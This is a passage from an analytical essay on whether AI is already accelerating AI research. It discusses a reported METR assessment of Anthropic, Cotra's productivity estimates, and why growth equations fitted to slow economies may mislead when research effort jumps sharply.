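Newer evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

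METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

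Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

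Even if the pace of progress did double, that would not show that it would keep accelerating with fixed inputs, because a single improvement in AI assistance can produce a similar result. Suppose that research effort normally triples every year, that λ and β are both 0.5, and that AI suddenly quadruples research effort but never improves again. Growth doubles at once. The faster progress then makes ideas harder to find sooner, so growth falls to 1.4 times its old rate after a year and 1.2 times after two. Over the first year it averages 1.6 times its old rate, which is inside METR's interval. It is therefore hard to tell a temporary boost from the start of an explosion using a year of data on the pace of progress.

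To keep growth at twice its old rate, AI has to contribute more each year, because researchers now use up the easier ideas twice as fast. In the example, hiring and new chips still triple research effort each year, so AI has to triple it again. Its contribution has to be fourfold at the start, 12-fold after one year and 36-fold after two, just to keep the pace from falling. For growth to accelerate, AI's contribution has to more than triple each year.

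Cotra makes the same argument and uses it to estimate how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling the rate of capability growth requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally, researchers' work has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra estimates a gain of about tenfold after allowing for the easier ideas researchers have already used up. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

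A 12-fold gain is three times the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, but it comes from more capable models. Even if it applied to all research effort, it would meet the 15% bar only if those models scored no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 already exceeded that limit, and Anthropic's newest internal models presumably score higher still. With an r of 1.89, the limit would be about 30 points.

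Cotra expects AI's contribution to compound, and argues that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. If progress has stayed at twice its old rate for a year, AI's contribution must have grown a great deal. But Anthropic was adding staff and chips during that time, so some of the growth may have come from running more AI systems on more hardware, and that growth would stop if hardware were fixed. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would need to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more chips, which they can't do with the public version of METR's assessment.

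The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed itself up. Software progress could therefore accelerate even if AI improved only slowly at work without clear scores. But if choosing good research directions depends on broad capabilities, AI can contribute less to its own improvement than its fast progress on well-specified tasks suggests.

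### Extrapolating far beyond past growth

These calculations all use an equation that economists fitted mainly to economies growing by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the AI research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

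Small errors in the exponents hardly matter when research effort grows slowly, but they matter a great deal when it jumps. Suppose productivity is growing by 2% a year and research effort suddenly rises by 4%. Productivity growth rises to 2.04% if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.5 and to 2.06% if it is 0.7, a difference too small for economists to detect. If effort instead rises 100-fold, growth is 10 times as fast with the lower λ and 25 times as fast with the higher one.

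Delays that hardly matter when research effort grows slowly could also become important when it grows fast. Chan and colleagues note that training a model can take three months or more. If effort grows by 4% a year, the effort of three months ago was only 1% smaller than today's, so it hardly matters whether current progress depends on today's effort or the earlier effort. If effort grows 100-fold in a year, the effort of three months ago was 68% smaller. The Jones equation contains no delay, so it would then overstate how quickly progress responds to growing effort.

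Chan and colleagues argue that automation could have a large effect, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as losing them slows it down. Suppose that researchers and experiments have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, and the number of experiments is fixed. Cutting the number of researchers to a tenth then divides research effort by 5.5, while raising it tenfold multiplies effort by only 1.8. The effect of having too few researchers is therefore a poor guide to the effect of having far more than the experiments can keep busy.

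The extrapolation is smaller for software than for whole economies, because researchers have observed r in software during rapid progress. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year, and the training efficiency of language models has roughly tripled each year. In nearly all of those data, however, people chose the ideas, and the number of researchers grew no more than a few-fold a year. The year that METR studied is one of the first in which AI did a substantial part of the research, and even then the numbers of people and chips were increasing.
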